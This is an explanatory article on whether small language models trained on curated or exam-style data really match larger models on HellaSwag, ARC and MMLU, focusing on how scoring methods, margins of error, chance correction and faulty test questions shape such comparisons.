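# Can small models trained on narrow, high-quality data match larger general models on HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU?

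## What is being compared

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a passage. It writes text by choosing a word and repeating the step. For most of the past decade, developers have improved these programs mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Other researchers keep the model small and take more care over the text it is trained on. Several of these teams have reported that their small models match general models several times larger on standard tests, most often the multiple-choice tests HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU. How well those reports hold up is still disputed.

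The comparison matters mainly because larger models take more computing to train and more memory to run. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reports that phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, took about 1,500 processor-hours to train, against more than 80,000 for Llama-7B, a general model from Meta roughly five times the size. The figure for phi-1.5 excludes the computing used to generate its training text with other models. When running, phi-1.5 took 3.5 gigabytes of memory and Llama-7B took 18. If careful data can make up for smaller size, a university can afford to train a capable model, and a phone or a robot can run one without a network connection. *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small model that the robotics team at Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker, built to run on board robots and in car cockpits.

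### Size and stages of training

"Small" and "large" refer to how many parameters a model has. Parameters are the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine every prediction. Phi-1.5 has 1.3 billion and IronLLM has 654 million, while GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, has 175 billion. Some recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Logos, described in *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), stores 10.2 billion but uses about 1.2 billion in any one pass through the network. Whether Logos counts as small depends on whether size is measured by memory or by computation.

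Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training starts with the parameters at random values. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model predicts a large body of text token by token, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or several more questions of the same kind. Fine-tuning then trains the same model further on a smaller set of examples. IronLLM's pre-training used 6.2 trillion tokens, after which Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it, beginning with several million sample conversations.

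A general model is pre-trained on broad web text and is not specialised in one subject or task. Curated data is text selected, filtered or written to a standard of quality. Some of it is synthetic, meaning another language model wrote it.

### Three procedures under one name

People use "narrow, high-quality data" to mean three different procedures, and they often cite evidence about one in arguments about another.

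Pre-training from scratch on curated data is the most radical approach. The model starts from random weights, so whatever it knows has to come from the curated text. Phi-1.5 was trained this way, on 30 billion tokens that were almost entirely synthetic. Calling this data "narrow" is slightly misleading, because Li and colleagues used 20,000 topics to seed the writing, and the text was more uniform in style and purpose than in subject. Curation is also a matter of degree, since even IronLLM, which counts as a general model, was trained on 6.2 trillion tokens that Yang and colleagues chose from a pool of nearly 20 trillion.

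Instruction fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of requests and good answers so that it does what it is asked. The set of pairs can be small, but the model has already been pre-trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text. Success with a few examples at this stage is therefore no evidence that a few examples would have been enough to train the model from scratch.

A model can also be fine-tuned on a single subject, such as medicine, or on a single task, which may be the test itself. *HellaSwag* (Zellers et al., 2019) gives an example of what can go wrong. In an earlier test called SWAG, a model picks the right ending for a short passage. BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored 86.7% after fine-tuning on thousands of SWAG items, while people score about 88%. Zellers and colleagues then trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, without the passages, and it still scored 74.8%. It could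 usually pick the right ending without understanding the scene, because the wrong endings came from a language model and had a recognisable style. When they tested a SWAG-trained BERT on HellaSwag, their new test, its score fell to 34.6%.

Phi-1.5, probably the best-known small model in this debate, had no instruction fine-tuning, according to Li and colleagues, so its scores are evidence about pre-training. But pre-training data can itself include instruction-style text. Phi-1.5's synthetic textbooks contained exercises with answers, which Li and colleagues tentatively credit for the model's ability to follow simple instructions. Yang and colleagues likewise found that adding more instruction-style text to pre-training can improve a base model's results, but they deliberately chose not to add more. A base model may therefore have trained on a fair number of questions and answers before any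 fine-tuning.

### Three multiple-choice tests

Questions in HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU nearly always have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. This makes low scores look better than they are. A model that scores 40% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday scenes. Here is an invented example: *A woman kneels beside a bicycle with a flat tyre. She levers the tyre off the rim and pulls out the inner tube. She* (A) pumps some air into the tube and listens for the leak; (B) folds the rim into the tube and puts it on; (C) rides the tube to the end of the drive and back; (D) pours the pump over the saddle and waits for it to dry. About 25,000 of the test's 70,000 items come from captions to video clips, and 45,000 come from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. The right ending is the one a person wrote. To produce the wrong ones,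 Zellers and colleagues had a language model write many more endings than they needed. They trained a classifier to tell human endings from machine endings, replaced the machine endings it caught easily, and repeated the cycle until the classifier's accuracy levelled off. Human annotators then removed any "wrong" ending that made sense. People score 95.6% on the test. The best model of 2019 scored 47.3%, even after fine-tuning on HellaSwag's training items. Li and colleagues suspect that the test depends more on memorised knowledge than its common-sense label implies, which would put small models at a disadvantage.

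ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of school science questions. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, gathered 7,787 of them from real examinations for pupils of about 8 to 13. Here is a made-up example: *A puddle on a playground has vanished by the afternoon of a sunny day. Where is most of the water now?* (A) in the air; (B) in the sun; (C) in the swings; (D) nowhere, because heat destroys water. The questions are split into an Easy Set of 5,197 and a Challenge Set of 2,590. A question went into the Challenge Set if two simple programs both got it wrong. One program searched a large body of web text for a sentence matching the question and an option, and the other measured how often words from the question and words from each option occur close together. "Easy" therefore means easy for word-matching software. The two sets are pitched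 at much the same level for pupils, with eighth-grade questions making up 41% of each.

ARC is unrelated to ARC-AGI, a series of abstract visual puzzles that shares its initials. Every base model in Vollmer's tables scores zero on ARC-AGI-2, including several that answer more than half of ARC's Challenge questions correctly.

MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), is the broadest of the three. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, which students collected from freely available practice exams and similar sources. A mid-level question might read: *Firms in a perfectly competitive industry are making large profits. In the long run one would expect* (A) new firms to enter; (B) existing firms to leave; (C) demand to vanish; (D) each firm to set its own price. The test is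 meant to measure what a model learned in pre-training, so the model takes it without fine-tuning and sees at most five solved examples before each question. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. The team estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score 89.8% in their own fields.

In 2020, MMLU scores seemed to depend almost entirely on model size. Versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters scored around 25%, no better than guessing, while the 175-billion-parameter version reached 43.9%. IronLLM has less than 1/250 as many parameters as that largest version and scores 55.7%. Better data may not be the only cause, because in the six years between the two models developers also changed the design of the networks and the amount of training text. To isolate the effect of the data, one needs a matched control, a second model trained identically except for the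 data. Contamination could also raise a score without any gain in ability, if test questions or close copies of them appear in the training data. Yang and colleagues searched for such overlaps and found that removing the affected questions changed most of their scores by no more than 2.5 points.

The number of questions limits how small a difference a test can detect. For a model that gets a share *s* of *n* questions right, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For scores near 50%, this is about 1.5 percentage points on the 1,172 questions of ARC's Challenge test set and 0.5 points on HellaSwag's 10,000, so a one-point lead on ARC means very little. The scoring method matters far more. An evaluator can check which answer text the model finds most probable without showing it the options together (completion scoring), or show all the options and check which letter it picks (multiple-choice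 scoring). Yang and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B scores 72.5% on ARC-Challenge, while Vollmer reports 40.4%, and the difference in scoring method probably explains most of that gap.

### Two tests of recall

A model can recognise the right answer on a multiple-choice test even if it could never have produced that answer itself. In closed-book recall, the model answers a factual question from memory, without options or search.

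TriviaQA began as a test of reading comprehension. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) took some 95,000 questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and supplied about six documents per question, in which a program was to find the answer. A typical question would be *Which Norwegian explorer led the first expedition to reach the South Pole?* Researchers later dropped the documents and used the questions to test models' memory. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) gave models the question alone, a set-up it named "closed-book question answering", and early runs on TriviaQA showed scores rising with model size.

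SimpleQA is much harder. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) presents 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. The facts are about as obscure as the month a minor television series first aired in Canada. A question was included only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong and a second person independently reached the same answer as the question's author. Larger models did better here too, with GPT-4o answering 38.2% correctly and the smaller GPT-4o mini 8.6%. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions, correcting wrong answers and removing near-duplicates.

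### The tests in late 2026

The strongest models have largely solved all three multiple-choice tests. Hendrycks and colleagues already described performance on HellaSwag as close to human level in 2020. Leading systems now match or exceed the human benchmark on MMLU, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report instead charts MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, and the top 15 models all score above 87% even on that. This condition is usually called saturation, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines as the point where the best models' scores are near a test's ceiling and the test can no longer reliably distinguish between them. The paper reports signs of saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

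By this definition, saturation concerns only the top models. Small base models still get widely different scores on the old tests, while many newer tests are of little use for comparing them because nearly every score is close to zero. Yang and colleagues say that most benchmarks are too hard to give stable results for a model of IronLLM's size. Reports on small models therefore still use the old tests. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a model trained on a single graphics processor, includes HellaSwag and both ARC sets among its six tests, and Yang and colleagues report results on HellaSwag, ARC, MMLU and TriviaQA.

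Vollmer's tables, from October 2026, cover all five tests, with the same prompts and scoring for every model. These are the results for five of the base models, in per cent:

| Base model | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | TriviaQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 54.9 | 40.4 | 52.9 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 65.9 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 32.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2 | 46.3 | 54.9 | 59.5 | 4.2 |
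| Nanbeige 4.2 3B | 75.9 | 55.6 | 75.8 | 27.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.4 | 55.9 | 74.6 | 64.9 | 4.4 |

SimpleQA Verified is too hard to separate models of this size, so TriviaQA is the more useful measure of recall here. Nanbeige, with 3 billion parameters, is level with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on ARC-Challenge and MMLU and a few points behind on HellaSwag, but it answers fewer than half as many trivia questions correctly. Nanbeige also does badly on DROP, a test that supplies the passage containing the answer, so part of its loss on TriviaQA may come from how it writes answers rather than from missing facts. Qwen3.5-2B and Llama 3.2 3B are a clearer comparison, because the Qwen model is ahead on DROP. It is also almost seven points ahead on MMLU, but it gets 33% of the trivia questions right, compared with Llama's 60%. Neither comparison has a matched control, so they don't show how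 much of the difference is due to data. They do suggest that an MMLU score may be a poor measure of how many facts a model can recall unaided.

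## How scoring choices change the comparison

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) lists ARC-Challenge scores for Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, that range from 54.9% to 78.6%, the highest being the paper's own measurement. The prompts, the number of solved examples and the rule for turning the model's probabilities into an answer all varied, and the rule made most of the difference. Because a score depends on the scoring method as well as the model, comparing a small model's score from one method with a large model's score from another tells us very little.

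### One question scored two ways

Take the invented question about the puddle that vanished on a sunny day. For completion scoring, the evaluator gives the model the question, the word "Answer:" and the text of one option, and repeats this for each of the four options. The model assigns a probability to each token of the option, given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole option. The products are tiny, so evaluators add up logarithms instead, and the option with the number closest to zero wins. With made-up figures:

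| Option | Tokens | Total log-probability | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the air | 3 | −6.0 | −2.0 | −0.60 |
| in the sun | 3 | −7.5 | −2.5 | −0.75 |
| in the swings | 3 | −12.0 | −4.0 | −0.92 |
| nowhere, because heat destroys water | 6 | −18.0 | −3.0 | −0.50 |

Each extra token lowers an option's total log-probability, so scoring by the total favours short options. Evaluators usually correct for this with length normalisation, which divides the total by the number of tokens or characters. In this example, the model gets the question right when scored by total or per token, but wrong when scored per character, because the last option is made of long words. Another correction subtracts the log-probability the option would have after the word "Answer:" alone, without the question. This helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase, such as "whirlpool bath" where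 most people would write "bathtub".

The choice of length correction can greatly change both the scores and the gap between models. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their average HellaSwag score was 57.5% when answers were ranked by total log-probability and 74.5% when ranked by log-probability per character. Pythia-1B gained 9 points from the change and Llama3-70B gained 19, so the gap between them grew from 31 points to 42.

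For multiple-choice scoring, the evaluator puts the question and all four lettered options into one prompt ending with "Answer:", then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D. If they are 0.41, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.25, the model has chosen A. Each letter is a single token, so the scores need no correction for length, and the model can compare the options with each other. But it must find the right answer and then connect that answer to its letter, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) named the second ability symbol binding and found that models differ greatly in it.

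### Why some models score at chance

A model that lacks symbol binding may lean towards one letter whatever the question. The right answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters, so it scores about 25% however much science it has absorbed. Gu and colleagues' results on ARC-Challenge, in per cent, show the pattern:

| Base model | Completion scoring | Multiple-choice scoring |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 38.1 | 26.4 |
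| StableLM2-1.6B | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 49.7 | 27.2 |
| Llama2-7B | 54.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 57.1 | 79.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 69.0 | 93.7 |

TinyLlama is typical of very small base models from that period. It scores clearly above chance when it only has to rate the text of each answer, but not when it has to give the answer's letter. The largest models gain about 25 points when the prompt includes the options.

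Size is only part of the explanation, though. Falcon-7B scores at chance when answering with letters, while StableLM2, less than a quarter of its size, does not, and Qwen2-0.5B reaches 48.4%. Training matters at least as much. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424 through pre-training and found that its multiple-choice score on MMLU stayed at chance for roughly the first 400 billion tokens, then climbed past its completion score. An earlier OLMo model of the same size never got that far. From the earlier model to the later one, the completion score on ARC-Challenge rose by 5 points and the multiple-choice score by 40. The later model is unlikely to have known that much more science, so most of the 40 points probably came from learning to use the letters.

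Scoring models on answer letters can make a small model look better than a large one. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, beats the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-7B by 23 points when scored on letters, but trails it by 2 points with completion scoring. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the smaller model was far more capable, when it had mainly learned the format of the test. Training on test-like questions is one obvious way to learn that format.

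Completion scoring can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding a large model's advantage. Llama3-8B leads Llama2-7B by only 3 points when the prompt leaves out the answer options, but by 27 points when it includes them. A small model that scored 55% by completion could be reported as level with Llama3-8B, but that result would be weak evidence of how the two compare when the options are shown, as they would be to a pupil taking the test.

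### The case of ARC-Challenge

Hiding the answer options is a particular problem on ARC-Challenge because many of its questions only make sense when the options are visible. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, gives the example of a question asking which option has the greatest mass. "Puppy" is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse. Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort the questions and estimates that 31% of the Challenge Set and 21% of the Easy Set are hard to answer without seeing the options.

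The published version of *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B's score on the ARC Challenge Set rises from 64% to 93% under multiple-choice scoring, where the prompt lists all the answer options. Qwen 2.5 32B rises from 59% to 94%, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 55% to 82%. Much of the Challenge Set's reputation for difficulty came from the scoring. Qwen 2.5 72B scores 20 points lower on it than on the Easy Set under completion scoring, but 4 points lower under multiple-choice scoring.

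Developers changed scoring methods around 2023 and 2024, mostly without saying so. Borchmann inferred which method each had used by running the models with both completion and multiple-choice scoring and checking which result was closer to the published one. Meta's published scores are 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, an apparent gain of 35 points. By Borchmann's measurements, the gain is about 7 points when both models are scored by completion and 12 when both are scored by multiple choice.

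In the same table, the scoring method determines whether Alibaba's Qwen 14B beats Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model five times its size. Qwen leads by 7 points (86.6% to 79.6%) under multiple-choice scoring, where the models see the answer options, but trails by 10 (47.3% to 57.4%) under completion scoring, where they don't. The published scores put Qwen ahead by 27 points (84.4% to 57.4%), but they aren't comparable because Alibaba's figure comes from multiple-choice scoring and Meta's from completion scoring.

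The effect is not limited to ARC, and it does not always run the same way. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, ran 22 models both ways without solved examples. Their averages, in per cent:

| Test | Completion scoring | Multiple-choice scoring |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.5 | 77.8 |
| MMLU | 40.1 | 63.6 |
| HellaSwag | 70.8 | 34.4 |

The ARC-Challenge scores that Yang and colleagues and Vollmer report for Qwen3.5-0.8B differ by 32 points, about what one would expect from these averages. HellaSwag reverses the pattern, probably because pre-training teaches models to continue a passage, while a lettered list of endings is an odd way to present the task. Solved examples in the prompt shrink the difference. With five examples, Gu and colleagues found that Llama3-70B scored 89% on HellaSwag by either method, but Llama3-8B still scored 18 points lower when it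 had to pick a letter.

### What the OLMES standard prescribes

Gu and colleagues designed OLMES to settle these choices in advance. It fixes the wording of the prompts and provides five hand-picked solved examples for each test. For completion scoring, it also fixes how scores are corrected. It divides them by the answer's length in characters for HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and MMLU, and subtracts the answer's probability without the question for ARC-Challenge. The evaluator runs every model with both scoring methods and keeps the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of OLMo models, follows this rule.

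The rule is sensible for following one model through training, or for ranking models of very different strength, because no model scores at chance merely because it can't link answer letters to the answers they label. The scores are also fairly stable. When Gu and colleagues varied the prompt wording, the examples or both for five models on three tests, the average across all variants stayed within 1.4 points of the standard score.

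OLMES makes models of different sizes harder to compare because their scores can come from different methods. TinyLlama's 38.1% on ARC-Challenge comes from completion scoring and Llama3-8B's 79.3% from multiple-choice scoring, so the 41-point gap reflects differences in both knowledge and symbol binding (linking each answer to its letter). Borchmann would drop completion scoring for nearly everything except tests of text continuation such as HellaSwag. ARC and MMLU would then have a single method, but TinyLlama's and Falcon-7B's scores would be indistinguishable from guessing. Reporting both scores for every model seems better than either policy, and takes little extra work once the evaluator has run both.

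Reporting only one score can also hide that another scoring rule would reverse the direction of an effect. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compared small models with compressed copies of themselves, which store each parameter less precisely. On HaluEval, where a model has to prefer a correct answer to a made-up one, compressing SmolLM2-1.7B to 4 bits per parameter appeared to raise accuracy by 9.8 points when completions were scored per token. With total log-probability, the change was 0.8 points, which was not significant. When answers were scored by option letter, accuracy fell by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 after averaging over two orders of the options. The measured effect of training data could also depend on the scoring rule, even in a study with a matched control that removes other differences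 between the models.

### Margins of error and the effect of guessing

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error given earlier, √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For scores of 40 to 50%, the margin is about 2.8 points on ARC-Challenge (1,172 questions), 1.0 on HellaSwag (10,042) and 0.8 on MMLU (14,042). OLMES uses only 1,000 HellaSwag questions to save computation, which widens the HellaSwag margin to about 3 points.

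When two models are compared, both scores are uncertain. If their errors were independent, the margin for the difference would be √2 times the margin for a single score, or about 4 points on ARC-Challenge, 1.4 on HellaSwag and 1.2 on MMLU. But models that answer the same questions tend to fail on the same ones, which reduces the margin. Let *d* be the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. For models with nearly equal scores, the margin is then about 1.96 × √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions. If *d* is 20%, the margin is 2.6 points on ARC-Challenge. Calculating *d* requires each model's answer to every question, not just its published total. Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that every evaluation should report this kind of uncertainty.

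Under OLMES, StableLM2 scores 50.6% on ARC-Challenge and Falcon-7B scores 49.7%, a difference within the margin of error. This is weak evidence that the two models are equally good, because a test with 1,172 questions could easily miss a real difference of 2 or 3 points. The margin of error also doesn't account for the choice of prompt or scoring method, which can change a score by ten times as much.

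Ratios between scores need a different correction. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest among four options, it scores 25 + 75*k* per cent. Turned round, this gives the score above chance:

*k* = (score − 25) / 75

On MMLU, TinyLlama-1.1B scores 33.6% under OLMES and Llama2-7B scores 46.2%. With about a sixth of the parameters, TinyLlama reaches 73% of the larger model's raw score, but only 41% after correcting for chance. The correction rescales scores so that 25%, the expected result of guessing, becomes zero, which gives 11% for TinyLlama and 28% for Llama2-7B. It never changes which model is ahead, but it matters for claims such as "90% of the performance at a tenth of the size", because raw ratios overstate the relative performance of weak models most. For scores very close to 25%, the corrected ratio is useless, since a point or two of luck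 can double it.

### Faulty questions

The formula also assumes that a model that can't work out the answer scores 25%, which is doubtful on HellaSwag. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the passage from every question and had ten models choose among the endings alone. On average, 68% of the choices were the same as with the passage. On 18% of the questions, all ten models chose the right ending without it. Zellers and colleagues had found this weakness in SWAG and built HellaSwag to avoid it.

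Their figures also show how much of the gap between small and large models depends on the passage. With it, Qwen 2.5 scores 66% at 1.5 billion parameters and 84% at 32 billion. Without it, the scores are 48% and 62%. An 18-point gap shrinks only to 14, so most of the larger model's lead could come from a better sense of which ending is well-formed English, with little need to understand the scene. (The larger model had also had instruction fine-tuning, so size may not explain the whole gap.)

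To find out what was wrong with the questions, Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042. It found:

- nonsensical wording in at least one wrong ending in 85.1% of questions;
- spelling or grammar mistakes in the wrong endings in 68.6%, in the passage in 30.9% and in the right ending in 24.1%;
- more than one acceptable ending in 8.0%;
- a wrong ending marked as the right one in 1.1%.

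The first of these figures is uncertain because the two people who checked 100 questions agreed only 40% of the time on whether a wrong ending was nonsensical. Several of the paper's authors also work at PleIAs, a company whose 1-billion-parameter model scored lowest of those tested, at 41%. That gives them a reason to dislike HellaSwag, although the experiment without passages is easy to repeat. They accept that HellaSwag is still useful when combined with other tests.

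Some of these faults affect small and large models about equally. Nearly all the models, whatever their size, score 2 or 3 points above their own average on questions with mistakes in the wrong endings. Mistakes in the right ending put small models at a modest disadvantage. On those questions the small models score 8 to 11 points below their own average, while the two 32-billion-parameter models lose 4 or 5 under completion scoring. The PleIAs model lost 10 points, about as much as the other small models, though training on carefully edited text might have made it more sensitive to such mistakes than models trained on messy web pages.

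MMLU's problems are mostly in the answer key and the wording. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 questions in each of the 57 subjects for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that 6.49% of the test's questions are faulty. Some have a wrong answer marked as correct, some have two right answers or none, and some lack information, such as one in econometrics referring to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere. The faults are concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions checked were faulty.

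Faulty questions have little effect on a comparison of total scores. If every model scores 25% on them, the gap between any two models shrinks by 6.5%, the share of questions that are faulty, so a true lead of 10 points appears as 9.4. Wrong answer keys hurt strong models slightly more, because a model that knows the right answer scores zero on those questions, while one that guesses scores 25% on average. Even if all the faults were of this type, the extra loss would be at most 1.6 points. Both effects slightly favor the weaker model, which is usually the smaller one.

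Within a single subject, though, leaving out faulty questions can change the ranking a lot. Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology when they did this. But only about 43 questions remained, the model tied for first with three others, and the next group of models was one question behind.

In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that they may have memorised the published answers, mistakes included. Memorisation would help any model, small or large, that had seen the test in training.

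### Checking a claim that a small model matches a large one

- Find the scoring method behind each number. If the numbers come from different publications and the methods are unknown, a gap of even 30 points on ARC-Challenge may reflect nothing else.
- Look for both scores. A small model that keeps up only with letters may be better at the format, and one that keeps up only by completion may be benefiting from the low ceiling on the large model's score.
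- Ignore leads of less than about 4 points on ARC-Challenge, or about 1.5 on HellaSwag and MMLU, unless the evaluator compared the models question by question.
- Subtract chance before reading anything into a ratio.
- Check how old the large model is. Llama2-13B scores 55.8% on MMLU under OLMES, and the newer Qwen2-1.5B scores 56.5%, so a small model can match a large one simply by being more recent.
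- Find out whether the small model trained on questions like those in the test.

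## Small models trained on exam-style questions

Small models trained on exam-style questions were already beating much larger ones in 2020. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU that year, UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters, had the highest score in their paper, 48.9%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, came second with 43.9%. UnifiedQA is a version of T5, a Google model pre-trained on web text, that its developers fine-tuned on existing collections of questions, including reading exams for schoolchildren. A version with 3 billion parameters scored 43.7%, nearly the same as GPT-3.

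UnifiedQA had ordinary pre-training on broad text, so its result shows how much training on exam-style questions can raise a small general model's score. It doesn't show the effect of curated pre-training data.

### Practice and the first MMLU scores

The MMLU paper compared models that had prepared for the test in very different ways:

| Model | Parameters | Preparation for the test | MMLU (%) |
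|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | five solved examples in the prompt | 43.9 |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | five solved examples in the prompt | 26.0 |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | fine-tuning on other question sets | 48.9 |
| UnifiedQA | 3 billion | the same | 43.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 60 million | the same | 29.3 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | fine-tuning on other question sets and some MMLU questions | 32.4 |
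| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | the same as GPT-2 | 27.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 223 million | the same as GPT-2 | 27.1 |

UnifiedQA was not trained on MMLU, and most of the subjects were new to it, but its training data included thousands of questions in the same multiple-choice format. *UnifiedQA* (2020) also reports that the model did well on many other question sets it was not trained on, as long as they used one of the four formats in its training data.

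UnifiedQA may also have benefited from an easier answer format. GPT-3 had to give the letter of the right option, which requires symbol binding, the ability to link each option to its letter. UnifiedQA wrote out an answer, and the evaluators picked the option that shared the most words with it. The smaller versions of GPT-3 may have scored at chance partly because they could not link the options to their letters.

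Other results suggest that much of UnifiedQA's score comes from fine-tuning on questions. *UL2* (2022) reports that an 11-billion-parameter T5 without this fine-tuning gets 27.5% on MMLU. Two versions of T0, a T5 model fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as requests, get 34.5% and 36.9%. None of these is a matched control for UnifiedQA, since the prompts and the exact T5 version differ, but the 21-point gap between UnifiedQA and the first T5 would be hard to explain without the fine-tuning.

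Fine-tuning on exam-style questions helped the other small models much less. GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT were trained on UnifiedQA's multiple-choice questions and on 1,825 MMLU questions that Hendrycks and colleagues had kept out of the test set. RoBERTa and ALBERT still scored below the smallest UnifiedQA, which was not trained on MMLU questions and has about half as many parameters as RoBERTa. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger pre-training data of T5, the model UnifiedQA is built on. If they are right, fine-tuning helped most when a model had already learned the relevant knowledge in pre-training.

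Hendrycks and colleagues found similar evidence on MMLU's professional law questions. RoBERTa scored 32.8% after they fine-tuned it on about 2,000 extra law questions. When they continued its pre-training on 1.6 million legal case summaries before fine-tuning, it scored 36.1%. They thought it implausible that a model could learn the law from practice tests alone.

### The number and kind of practice tasks

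Google's Flan-T5, from 2022, was fine-tuned on many more tasks. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, lists 1,836 of them. The 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5 also scored above GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU. The fine-tuning tasks again excluded MMLU's questions, though many of them involved question answering.

An earlier Google experiment suggested that small models were poor candidates for this kind of training. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes fine-tuning models of five sizes on about 40 tasks and testing them on types of task left out of the training. The models with 68 and 137 billion parameters improved, while those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. The paper suggests that learning the training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity.

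Flan-T5 is hard to reconcile with that explanation, which implies that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 1,836 tasks should have done even worse. Greater variety may have helped by making it harder for the model to rely on patterns specific to a few tasks. But Flan-T5 also started from a different base model and trained on worked reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. The tests also differed, since the 2021 experiment used unfamiliar types of task, whereas MMLU uses new questions in a familiar format. UnifiedQA did well on MMLU after training on far fewer datasets, which suggests that similarity to the test matters at least as much as the number of tasks.

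### Training on a benchmark's own questions

HellaSwag and ARC come with training questions, so a model can practise on items from the same source as the test, which researchers then call in-distribution. GPT-3 scored 79.3% on HellaSwag with a few examples in the prompt, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). ALUM, a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa with well under a billion parameters, scored 85.6%. But another fine-tuned model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 75.4%, lower than GPT-3.

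ALUM's lead is weak evidence of better common sense in general. Zellers and colleagues left some categories of activity out of HellaSwag's training set, and fine-tuned models did worse on those. Even in these categories, the wrong endings came from the same machine process as those in the training set, so a fine-tuned model could still recognise their style.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured what a benchmark's own questions add to more recent models. They fine-tuned each model on questions paired with their right answers, then tried adding wrong answers as negative examples. They used completion scoring throughout. The results, in per cent:

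| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | Right answers | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made little difference, even with 6,615 ARC questions or 39,905 HellaSwag questions. It raised the probability of right answers but barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones.

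To use the wrong answers, Hamdan and Yuret trained two copies of each model separately, one to produce right answers and the other to produce wrong ones. They then scored each option by its log-probability under the right-answer copy minus its log-probability under the wrong-answer copy.

In an invented example for the puddle question, the right-answer copy gives "in the air" a per-character score of −0.58 and "nowhere, because heat destroys water" a score of −0.50. On its own, it would choose the second option, which is wrong. If the wrong-answer copy gives the two options −0.70 and −0.45, subtracting its scores from the right-answer copy's leaves +0.12 and −0.05, so the method chooses "in the air". Subtraction removes much of what makes an option probable for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as smooth wording or a fitting topic.

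The method needed very few wrong answers. Increasing their number from 64 to 128 raised Mistral's ARC score by nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of right answers typically added less than one point. The method worked about as well with the original model in place of the copy trained on right answers. Even training the wrong-answer copy on irrelevant text helped. Mistral still reached 70% when HellaSwag endings were used as the "wrong answers" to ARC's science questions.

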